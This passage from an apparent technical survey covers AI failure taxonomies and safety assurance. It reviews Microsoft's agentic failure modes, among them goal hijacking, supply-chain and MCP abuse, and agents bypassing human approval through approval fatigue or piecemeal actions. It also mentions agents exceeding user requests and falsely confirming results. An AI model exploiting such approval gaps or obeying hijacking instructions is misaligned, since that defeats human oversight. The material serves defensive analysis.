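| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The weaker models failed in more ways at once. Sebin and colleagues describe how small early mistakes in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning led it away from its instructions and finally off the task. GPT-OSS-120B also lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, which never happened with Gemini-3-Flash. An engineer who treated these modes as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

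Some of the modes do little harm. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs included repeated steps, because it can make sense to repeat a reading to check whether a repair has worked. This kind of repetition isn't a failure in the usual engineering sense, since the agent still does what its users require.

Sebin and colleagues therefore compare successful and failed runs to separate "fatal" modes from those that an agent can recover from. Their lists are inconsistent, though, because wrongly confirming a result is the most prominent fatal mode in one and recoverable in another. A team that wants to rank the modes should make the same comparison with traces from its own system.

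The choice of remedy also seems to matter. Sebin and colleagues report that better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while changes to the system's structure improved it by up to 53%. The structural changes included an extra agent that kept reminding the others of what had happened so far and a fixed set of rules for when to stop. Both figures are upper limits and come from separate write-ups, so the comparison is rough.

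*MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models judging the same failure could disagree about its detailed cause, even when given the same information and definitions. A single model's totals for broad categories may therefore be more reliable than its counts of individual failure modes.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, a communication breakdown in MAST's terms. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier agents had supplied any real evidence, which fits MAST's verification category. In a third, the agents settled on a middle value, and no single MAST mode fitted well. Each agent may have had good reason to move its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates, so a reviewer who read the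 messages one by one might not have found a mistake.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

MAST is based on agents doing ordinary tasks, without anyone trying to mislead them. In April 2025, Microsoft published a broader taxonomy that includes attacks, the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses, collected failures from internal tests, then refined the list with other Microsoft teams and through interviews with outside developers. Microsoft describes the work as a failure modes and effects analysis of current and expected future systems, so some entries were predictions.

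The taxonomy classifies each failure along two dimensions, one of which is whether it concerns security or safety. A security failure damages the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by letting an attacker change an agent's goal. A safety failure harms users or society, for example when an agent gives some users worse service without being told to.

The other distinction is between "novel" and "existing" failures. Novel failures occur only in agents, for example in the messages they send each other. Existing failures, such as bias and false statements, also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more serious in agents.

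Security refers to effects on the system, while safety refers mostly to effects on people, so one event can involve both. If an attacker changes an agent's goal and the agent then gives patients bad advice, an analyst should record both effects. The distinction between novel and existing failures will also shift as agents become common. A team can use it to identify which of its old tests are unlikely to be enough, but not to judge how dangerous a failure is.

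Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) introduced version 2.0 in June 2026, after a year of attacks on deployed systems. Microsoft says that this experience confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. Agents had also changed, since many could now operate ordinary screens and connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The new version adds seven modes:

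| New mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tool or template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent towards another goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and the agent in charge does not check |
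| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but misleads the agent |
| Session context contamination | Misleading information from early in a long session affects later steps |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way that agents connect to tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its own design, which can help an attacker |

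Several of these failures happen between parts that may each follow their own rules. In inter-agent trust escalation, the agent in charge might be allowed to give administrators more access, and give it to another agent that claims to be an administrator because nothing independently checks that agent's identity. Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of each agent's identity for high-risk uses.

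The most consistently exploited weakness was an older entry, the bypassing of human approval. Sometimes people received so many requests that they stopped reading them carefully. In other cases, no single step clearly needed a review, but the combined result did. An approval step that considers each action separately can work correctly every time and still allow such a result.

Microsoft suggests that the system break combined actions into parts before asking for approval, and base the request on the commands the agent will run rather than the agent's description of them. The system should also require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Detecting a gradual build-up also requires monitoring the whole session.

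Microsoft reports "very high frequency" for these bypasses but gives no counts. Even counts would not show the rate in ordinary use, because a red team deliberately looks for weaknesses. The new modes all concern attacks or information that helps attackers, so the revision adds little about accidental failures between agents. A team would therefore benefit from using MAST alongside it.

### Cascades in human-AI collaboration

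*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, August 2026) follows what happens to people who work with AI for months or years, which neither taxonomy does. It combines studies from fields including healthcare, journalism and defence, and divides collaboration into four stages. First, an organisation allocates tasks to people and AI. Second, the people and the AI interact. Third, people get feedback about how well the AI performs. In the fourth stage, adoption, the AI becomes part of everyday work.

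These are stages of working together, unlike the engineering stages of design, testing and operation that other taxonomies use. Dividing a task badly in the first stage can cause problems in all the others. For example, a person whose only job is to click "approve" may gradually lose track of the situation and be unable to take over later.

Across the four stages, the researchers find six groups of risks, which they call clusters:

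| Risk cluster | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trust miscalibration | People rely on AI more or less than its performance justifies |
| Cognitive burden | People have to interpret and check more than they can manage |
| Accountability gap | It is unclear who is responsible for a decision |
| Capability erosion | People lose skills that they no longer practise |
| Goal misalignment | AI pursues a measure such as efficiency at the expense of human or professional values |
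| AI anxiety and technostress | Fear of replacement and the strain of new tools exhaust people |

The taxonomy's main addition is a set of links between the clusters, so that a failure in one can cascade into others. One cascade begins with explanations meant to make AI easier to supervise. Suppose managers at the fictional airport of Larwood and colleagues ask for detailed reasons with each recommended landing sequence:

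1. Every recommendation now comes with half a page of explanation.
2. Each explanation takes 30 seconds to read. With 40 recommendations an hour, reading takes up 20 minutes of the controller's time.
3. The controller begins to skim, and treats a fluent, detailed explanation as a sign that the recommendation is sound.
4. The system recommends putting a small aircraft too close behind a large one, and the controller approves it without a proper check.

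The explanation may have been accurate and the display may have worked perfectly, so a separate review of each might find nothing wrong. But the two, combined with the controller's workload, led to uncritical acceptance.

The cascade can continue, because controllers who accept recommendations for long enough may lose practice at planning sequences themselves and so depend more on the system. Ahmed, Anni and Rony also describe a loop in which exhausted workers cope by handing more tasks to AI, which makes them still more dependent on it. They expect groups of agents to worsen this, because a person has to reconcile the agents' outputs and trace mistakes that have passed from one agent to another.

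A remedy for one risk can increase another. The airport might require controllers to make their own plan before they see the recommendation, which would help them notice if the recommendation was bad. But this would take time, and an overloaded controller might enter a token plan just to reach the next screen. The airport would have to reduce the number of recommendations or add staff for the remedy to work.

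The model is a synthesis of published literature and has not yet been tested empirically. According to the paper, the strength and direction of the proposed links are largely untested. Many of the studies it draws on were short laboratory experiments, which are poorly suited to showing how skills decline over years.

The experiment with nurses gives one reason to doubt that overload is a necessary step, because misleading predictions harmed the nurses' judgement without any sign that they were making too little effort.

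An engineer can still use the cascade in a hazard analysis as a possible explanation for an operator approving something unsafe. Each link is then an assumption to test with the people who will do the job. For the landing system, the team could show controllers the same recommended sequences in a simulator, some of them deliberately bad, with short and long explanations, then measure workload and count how many bad sequences the controllers approve. If long explanations increase both, the cascade becomes more plausible. If they increase approvals of bad sequences but not workload, the team should look for another cause, such as explanations that make wrong answers more persuasive.

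## How failure modes are used in an assurance case

Before a failure mode on a worksheet can support a claim about safety, an engineer has to connect it to a hazard, set a requirement that keeps the hazard rare, claim that the component meets the requirement, and find evidence for that claim. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) reports that few researchers have tried to connect the requirements for an AI component systematically to those for the whole system.

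### From a missed lane marking to a claim

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's position in the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the car travels at 31 metres a second (about 112 km/h).

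One failure mode is that the model misses a marking. A single miss does little harm, because the tracker can extrapolate from earlier images. A long run of misses can shift the estimated centre of the lane, so the car steers towards the wrong place.

| Step | Entry for the missed marking |
|---|---|
| Category | Missed detection |
| Hazard | The car leaves its lane unintentionally |
| System requirement | The car stays in the safe part of the road, with less than one failure in 100 million hours |
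| Perception requirements | The position error does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row, and the tracker does not extrapolate for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model requirements | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Claim | The model meets these requirements throughout the operational design domain |
| Evidence | Tests on labelled images from each set of conditions |
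| Remaining doubt | Whether these thresholds keep the hazard rare enough, and whether the test images represent the road |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of the markings it reports that are real. The last three rows are illustrative, because Shahbeigi and colleagues derive requirements but do not test a detector.

An ordinary requirement might be that the detector shall report the lane markings whenever they are visible. No trained model could do this every time, so Shahbeigi and colleagues also specify a measure, a threshold, the number of images over which to judge it, and how often the component may fail. They treat 0.94 seconds as 94 images, which implies 100 images a second, so the 143 images last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

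To cover the operational design domain, Shahbeigi and colleagues start with one set of conditions, such as a sunny highway, and add others, such as rain, until the sets together cover everything relevant to the model. Experts decide what is relevant, and might include the state of the road surface but leave out the air temperature. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the team to record what it leaves out, which lets a reviewer challenge the omissions.

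### Weak links in the numbers

Shahbeigi and colleagues give a reason for each step from the system requirement to the model requirements, so a reader can check the reasoning, but several of the steps are weak.

To set the accuracy threshold, they assume that errors tend to persist, with a growth factor of 1.05, and limit the probability of failure over 143 images to 6 in 10 billion. They calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then relax the threshold to 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1% of images, about four times as many. They justify this by citing validation results and other protections in the car, but don't show the calculation.

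The 2.7% is doubtful too. They don't print the formula, but this one reproduces their figure:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here P is the probability of an error in the first image, and each error makes the next one 5% more likely. With P at 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 images, which is impossible because they are probabilities. If they are capped at 1, P can be as high as 0.24, and an accuracy of 0.889 is more than enough. But if each error made the next one 20% more likely, P could be no higher than about 0.07, and 0.889 would be too low. The required accuracy therefore depends on the growth factor, which somebody needs to measure.

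The requirement for the position of the markings limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue more convincingly that probabilities can't deal with a failure that certain inputs always trigger. If the model never recognises a particular kind of worn marking, it will fail on every image for as long as that marking continues. They want developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals one that testers can reproduce.

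### Arguing over outputs and causes

Even if the car misses no markings, it can still leave its lane by following one that road workers have removed. Smith and colleagues call this failure mode "expected and accurate", because an accurate output leads to a hazard under conditions that the developers could have planned for. They provide an argument pattern for it, which is a template in Goal Structuring Notation that engineers fill in for their own component.

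The top claim is that the developers have acceptably managed this mode for a given component and hazard. Two branches support it:

- **Outputs.** For each output, the engineer shows either that it is not hazardous when accurate, or that the system masks it when it crosses the safety threshold. Masking means stopping the output from affecting the car. This option rests on an assumption that the system can detect the crossing.
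- **Causes.** For each known cause of the mode, the engineer shows that the developers have dealt with it.

An engineer can't examine every distance that the lane detector might report, so the outputs branch must cover groups of outputs, such as all distances measured to removed markings. These distances are hazardous even when accurate, so masking is the only option. A monitor that checks the distance against the same camera image won't detect the hazard, because the distance is correct. The monitor needs another source of information, such as an up-to-date map of the temporary lanes. Without one, the assumption about detection is false and this branch fails.

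For the causes branch, the developers could add images of roadworks to the training data and test the model on roadworks it has not seen. This would help even if no monitor could detect the problem. Masking can work even when nobody knows the cause, as long as the system can detect that the output is dangerous. A case with good evidence in both branches is therefore better protected against a gap in either.

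The engineer repeats the pattern for each hazard the component could contribute to. Smith and colleagues describe similar patterns, with different causes, for their other three failure modes.

### From the modes to the whole component

A further pattern combines the claims about the four modes into a claim about the component. Its reasoning, which Smith and colleagues also see as the basis of FMEA, runs as follows:

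1. The four modes account for everything the component contributes to the hazard.
2. The developers have acceptably managed each mode.
3. Therefore, they have acceptably managed the component's whole contribution.

The conclusion depends on the first statement. Any output is either accurate or not, and either expected or not, but these categories don't cover a component that contributes to a hazard by producing no output. If the lane detector freezes, there is no value whose error an analyst could measure. The detector might also use so much of a shared processor that the braking software runs late.

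The list of causes is even more likely to have a gap. If nobody knows that low sun on wet tarmac hides lane markings, the engineer can find evidence for every listed cause, and the diagram will look finished even though this cause is missing.

The reasoning can also fail when components interact. Suppose a car has one AI component that finds the lane and another that tracks the vehicle ahead. Each hands its task to the driver when its output looks unsafe, and simulator tests show that drivers can cope with either handover. If low sun affects both components at once, the driver has to take over steering and braking together. The argument for each component may be sound, but nobody has shown that a driver can cope with both handovers at the same time.

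An engineer can expose these weaknesses by treating the first statement as a claim that needs its own evidence, such as separate analyses by two teams, a comparison with past incidents, and a record of how often testing still reveals new failure modes. A separate claim should cover interactions, supported in part by an STPA of the whole car.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for an AI component's safety into four categories and argues that one category alone is usually not enough. The examples concern a pedestrian detector.

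| Category | Example | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Count the missed pedestrians in a representative set of tests | Tests can't cover every situation, and failures may cluster in rare ones |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Measure how errors change with fog, and whether they come in runs | A weakness that is easy to measure may have little to do with dangerous failures |
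| Operation-time measures | Compare the camera's results with radar | The check may miss some of the same pedestrians |
| Design-time measures | Add foggy images, change the model or restrict where the car may drive | The team has to measure again to find out whether the change worked |

An assurance case starts with an acceptance criterion, a limit on how often the system may fail. Burton says that ISO 21448, the standard on harm from functions that work as built, requires these criteria to be numerical. It also requires validation targets, which are test results that would support the claim that the system meets them.

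For each weakness k, the engineer measures a property of the model, E(k), and the share of the resulting errors that operation-time measures catch, OT(k). Simplified slightly, Burton's argument is:

If E(k) ≥ VT(k) and OT(k) ≥ DC(k) for every k, then infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC.

VT(k) is the validation target, DC(k) is the share of errors that must be caught, λ is the system's failure rate, and AC is the minimum acceptable rate of success. The inference is inductive, so the conclusion could be false even if every measurement meets its target. Burton calls this gap between evidence and conclusion a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible.

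Suppose the model misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and radar catches 90% of those misses. The system then misses 1 in 10,000. But if the team measured that 90% on pedestrians in plain view, and most of the people the model misses are behind parked vans, the radar might catch only half of the misses. The system would then miss 1 in 2,000. The team therefore has to test the radar on the kinds of pedestrians the model misses.

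A failure mode that nobody has listed has no k in this argument, and therefore no target. Direct measurement could still reveal it, but only if the tests happen to include a situation that triggers it. Burton expects teams to repeat the cycle several times, and thinks that for many applications they will not find a convincing argument until they narrow the conditions in which the system may operate.

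### A quantified argument

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to connect a safety target for a whole system to measurements of a trained model. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. The argument has five steps:

1. A HAZOP identifies deviations. Applying "wrong value" to the data that the object detector sends to the path planner gives misclassification as a cause and a collision as one consequence.
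2. The analysts write out the chain of events that leads from the cause to the consequence.
3. They combine the chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an unwanted event. Here the event is that the vehicle comes too close to a pipe or cable.
4. They divide the tolerable probability of that event among the components, which gives the classifier a target.
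5. A reliability model estimates whether the classifier meets the target.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the vehicle is allowed to come too close in at most 1 of every 100,000 encounters. It comes too close only if the classifier misidentifies the pipe and the acoustic guidance also fails. The guidance fails 1 time in 100, so if the two failures are independent, the classifier can be wrong up to 1 time in 1,000. But if the guidance fails in 1 in 10 of the cases where the classifier is wrong, a classifier with that error rate will let the vehicle come too close ten times as often as allowed.

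Dong and colleagues suggest basing the system's target on the performance of human divers and remote operators. They found little data on how safely people do this work, and urge the industry to collect it. Until that data exists, the number at the top of the fault tree and the classifier's target both have a weak basis.

Their reliability model divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates the probability that a random input in service will be misclassified:

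λ = Σ Op(i) · λ(i)

Op(i) is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ(i) is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. Weighting λ(i) by Op(i) makes errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones. In a simple two-dimensional test with 62,500 cells, the average error over all cells was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% weighted. The weighted figure was higher because inputs were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where mistakes tend to occur.

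The same classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test examples wrong, so an engineer should be careful about using the lower figure. One concern is that, for a cell with no data, the researchers sample points in the cell and treat the model's most common answer as correct. If the model is consistently wrong there, the estimate leaves out those errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where such regions exist, and these regions matter most for unknown failure modes.

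The reported margin of error also needs checking. For the two-dimensional test, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004, or a standard deviation of 0.002. Its formula for the upper confidence limit should then give about 0.88%, but the paper reports 0.49%. Either the reported variances are really standard deviations, or the limit is far too low.

For images, there are too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images and test a sample of cells. They also tried the model on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Training on deliberately altered images, which is meant to make a model more robust, reduced average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that such training can make a model less reliable overall, so a team that fixes one weakness needs to repeat the measurements for the others.

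Dong and colleagues develop the detailed argument only for classification, leaving out the claims about locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them. A vehicle could correctly identify every pipe, and so meet its target, but still hit one because it misjudged the distance. They think similar models could cover the missing functions, but somebody would have to develop a measure of reliability for each.

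### Trusting the component or guarding it

No list of failure modes is certain to be complete, and engineers disagree about how to deal with any that are missing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two positions. Engineers who take the trustworthiness perspective seek assurance of the AI component itself, through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. Those who take the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure by conventional means.

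The main objection to relying on the component is that nobody can test or understand it well enough. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again. Evidence for a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

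Conventional software avoids this problem because reviewers can examine its design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a given period of successful testing can support a reliability claim for a period roughly ten times as long. Operators can then start with a few systems and extend the claim as they gain experience. Reviewers have no comparable grounds for confidence in a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept, however, that statistical testing may be enough for some lower-stakes uses that need only modest reliability.

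A guard avoids much of the difficulty because it checks for danger without having to identify the cause. For example, an AI component might fly an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The guard works the same way whether the cause is bad training data, an attack or something nobody has thought of. The engineers still need a complete list of hazards, since this guard would not prevent a collision inside the area.

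The most serious objection to guards is that many would need AI to detect hazards, and would then need the same assurance as the components they guard. A guard that protects pedestrians, for example, has to detect them. Conventional emergency braking can stop a car for an obstacle ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Frequent hard braking can also be unacceptable in itself.

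Using two different AI systems helps, but it is hard to say how much. If each fails once in 10,000 times, both will fail together once in 100 million times, provided their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to establish this by testing, and some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

One proposal is to use several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. In a car, the main AI system would drive, a differently built AI system would watch for danger, and a simple conventional system would brake in an emergency. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The second system detects only an unidentified obstacle and changes lanes. Without the second system, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment.

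In this design, the strong safety claim depends on the emergency system. The second AI system only has to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, and modest evidence can support this much weaker claim. But the emergency system protects only against hazards it can detect. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency crews, and braking would not have helped with those.

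Bloomfield and Rushby see the two positions as ends of a spectrum. Guarding is clearly the better choice where a simple check can detect the hazard, as with the aircraft. For a car in a city, engineers will probably need both approaches, and the assurance case should state how much of the safety claim depends on the AI components.

### What guidance asks for

The University of York's guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and supplies argument patterns for it. AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples before release, not large language models.

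The data stage addresses several causes of failure. The team has to specify and justify four properties of its data:

- relevance, which would rule out images of foreign signs that the car will never meet
- completeness, which would reveal a lack of foggy images
- accuracy, which covers wrong labels
- balance between the classes

AMLAS does not cover how to find the failure modes of the whole system. Its first argument pattern includes the assumption that earlier safety work has correctly identified the requirements for the AI component. If that work missed a failure mode, a team could complete all six stages without noticing.

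Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that detects stop signs. They start from three failure modes and give each a requirement:

| Failure mode | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misses a stop sign | Detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of one |
| Reports a sign that is not there | Does so in less than 1% of images |
| Puts a sign in the wrong place | Locates signs to within 1.2 metres |

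If the first requirement lets testers pool the images of all signs, a model could pass by detecting 19 of every 20 signs in all their images and never detecting the twentieth. The car would then drive past 1 stop sign in 20. Testers can avoid this by also setting a minimum detection rate for each sign.

Paterson and colleagues translate the three requirements into one score for the developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the model must also achieve in rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions. Models with the same score can fail in different ways, since one might miss more signs but locate the rest more precisely. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three requirements.

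The standards have different requirements. Burton describes ISO 21448 as covering weaknesses in a function, the conditions that trigger them, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In 2022, Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, both then in preparation, should refer to a causal model of failure and state what makes an assurance argument effective.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US organisation Underwriters Laboratories, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. These measure whether the claims in an assurance case still hold in service. For example, a case might claim that a car always stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. If cars often come closer, something in the design or the argument is wrong, even if they haven't hit anyone. These indicators are useful for unknown failure modes because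 they can show that a problem exists before anyone has identified it.

### Claims about the operator

Claims about people can appear in several parts of an assurance case, often without the evidence engineers would demand for similar claims about a machine. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Place in the argument | Claim | Evidence that is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a hazardous output | The driver takes over before the car leaves its lane | How long drivers need when they are not expecting a problem |
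| Operation-time measure | A reviewer catches 99% of the AI's errors | How many errors reviewers catch when errors are as rare as in service |
| Fault tree | The AI and the operator rarely fail together | How operators perform on the cases that defeat the AI |
| Safety target | The system is at least as safe as a person | How often people have accidents in the same task and conditions |

Sometimes comparing times is enough to reject the claim. The lane-keeping car may have a position error of more than 0.66 metres for up to 1.43 seconds. Since people can take seconds to minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act, the case should not depend on the driver to correct such an error.

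A claim about a reviewer's success rate takes much more work to check. If reviewers catch all of 299 errors in a test, an engineer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 99% of errors like those. But if the AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 decisions to see 299 errors. A team can shorten the test by adding artificial errors. However, reviewers who see an error every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than those who see one a month, so the test would probably overstate their success rate in normal use.

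The claim in the fault tree is also doubtful. In the experiment with nurses, misleading predictions made their judgement worse in many cases that they handled easily without AI. An engineer who multiplied the AI's error rate by the nurses' usual error rate would therefore underestimate how often both go wrong. A better estimate would require measuring how nurses perform after seeing a wrong prediction.

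Displaying more information may not help an operator notice an AI component's mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, cabin air came from the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine had failed and shut it down. Several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first explanation, and 47 people died. An assurance case that relies on an operator to notice such mistakes therefore needs tests in which the operator starts with the wrong idea of what has happened.

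## Whether the categories are complete and analysts agree on them

An assurance argument that deals with failure modes one at a time depends on a complete list, and on engineers who understand its categories in the same way. Researchers can test a taxonomy by asking:

- Do people who classify the same failures separately choose the same categories?
- Do the categories fit failures that nobody used to build them?
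- Do analysts who use the taxonomy find more hazards than analysts who don't?

Many recent studies answer the first question, few answer the second, and hardly any answer the third.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders can agree often by luck, especially about a rare category. If each of them picks 5 incidents in 100 at random, they will agree on about 90 of the 100, mostly because both left the same incidents out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

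κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if they chose independently, with each coder using each category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders decide whether a failure mode applies to each of 100 incidents:

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
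|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 10 | 5 |
| First coder says no | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 incidents, so p_o is 0.90. Each says yes 15% of the time, so p_e is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745. Kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or 0.61.

Values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, by the guide's rule of thumb. But 0.61 is not very reassuring here, because the coders agreed on only 10 of the 20 incidents to which at least one of them said yes.

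A high percentage of agreement can hide disagreement about a rarely used category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how people respond to AI incidents. Its two coders agreed on 97% of 300 records about whether courts or police had intervened, and on 97% about whether anyone had introduced protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa was 0.91 for the first category but 0.17 for the second, because the coders agreed on only one of the 10 records that either of them had put in the second category.

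### Agreement on the 12 modes

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, two researchers independently coded 139 of the 695 incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 for "accumulated behavioural drift" to 0.93 for "unclear agent role", and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. In an earlier check on 50 candidate incidents, their kappa was 0.85 on whether an incident belonged in the study.

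These are good figures, but the two coders had developed the modes themselves over more than 16 rounds of revision and had already discussed many borderline cases. An engineer who has only the written definitions would probably agree with the coders less often.

Some of the figures also rest on very few cases. "No effective repair" applies to 6% of the whole collection, so a sample of 139 should contain about eight examples. If each coder marked eight incidents, kappa would be 0.87 if seven were the same and 0.73 if six were. The coders then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so for most incidents the published labels come from one person's reading.

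### Why other studies get higher or lower figures

Practice makes a large difference to how well analysts agree. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, reports that its three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 in their fifth round. Coders for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. In later checks, agreement between people was 0.61 to 0.79. The definitions may have improved between rounds, or the coders may have learned each other's habits, and bringing in a new coder would show which.

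*Coherence Collapse* (2026), which covers coding agents, comes closer to that test. A second researcher used the category definitions to label 100 failures without seeing the existing labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.80 with three broad categories, and fell to 0.71 and then 0.68 as the categories became finer. Finer categories can help identify a more specific repair, but they also give analysts more distinctions to disagree about.

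Agreement also depends on what the coder has to judge. In the study of research agents, coders agreed more easily when a failure left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the final report. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports average agreement of 0.76 over 330 cases. Its two experts reached 0.88 on whether a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view, but 0.65 on whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning. A coder can check the first against the right answer, but for the second has to judge why the agents reached their conclusion.

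For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. In 74% of cases, all three located the failure at the same point in the run. But agreement was weaker on whether a failure belonged in the category for repeated or stalled progress (kappa was only 0.37), and the researchers wrote an explicit decision rule for that category. The difficulty is understandable, since successful runs can include repeated steps too.

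Agreement also depends on the evidence coders see. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 for one category, "the confidence trap", when labels were based on a set of signals about each conversation, and 0.51 when they were based only on the transcript. Coders who see a digest may agree because whoever prepared it has already made the hard judgements. Wang and colleagues coded from news reports, so their kappas can't show whether an investigator with the agent's logs would choose the same failure modes.

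Language models also disagree when they assign failure modes. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same agent failures in six tasks, and their kappa for the failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. The two lowest figures came from tasks with more complex taxonomies. The comparison covered only failures that both models had marked as important and placed at roughly the same steps, which should have made agreement easier. A team that uses one model to label thousands of records should therefore have a second model label a sample of them.

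### Whether new cases fit

To test coverage, Wang and colleagues took a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 database records that their searches had not retrieved. They found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, and all fitted an existing failure mode. At that rate, the searches missed about 228 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of those that qualified.

The team concludes that the taxonomy is saturated, meaning that further cases no longer produce new categories. But 23 cases can't rule out a fairly common gap. If a share p of the missed incidents needs a new mode, the chance that 23 of them include none is:

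(1 − p)²³

This equals 0.05 when p is 0.122, so with 95% confidence the true share is at most about 12%, which could still be around 28 of the 228 missed incidents. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 incidents without a misfit.

The calculation assumes that the 23 are a random sample of the missed incidents and that each is independent evidence. The sampling supports the assumption of randomness, but only for incidents in the two databases. Independence would be doubtful if several of the 23 involved the same product failing in the same way.

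It also assumes that the coders would recognise a misfit. This is harder to accept, because the people who built the taxonomy also judged whether the new cases fitted it. Some of its modes are also broad. "Boundary violation", for example, covers almost anything an agent does beyond its user's request, and applies to 38% of the incidents. A broad enough category would fit any incident, so coverage means little unless coders also agree on the labels. The test would be stronger if outside coders labelled the cases and could answer "none of these".

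Wang and colleagues think their taxonomy is likely to need a new failure mode for agents that act for parties with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller. None of their 695 incidents involved such agents, and more sampling from the same records might not reveal the gap until these agents are common.

### Estimating what the databases miss

A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists of them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

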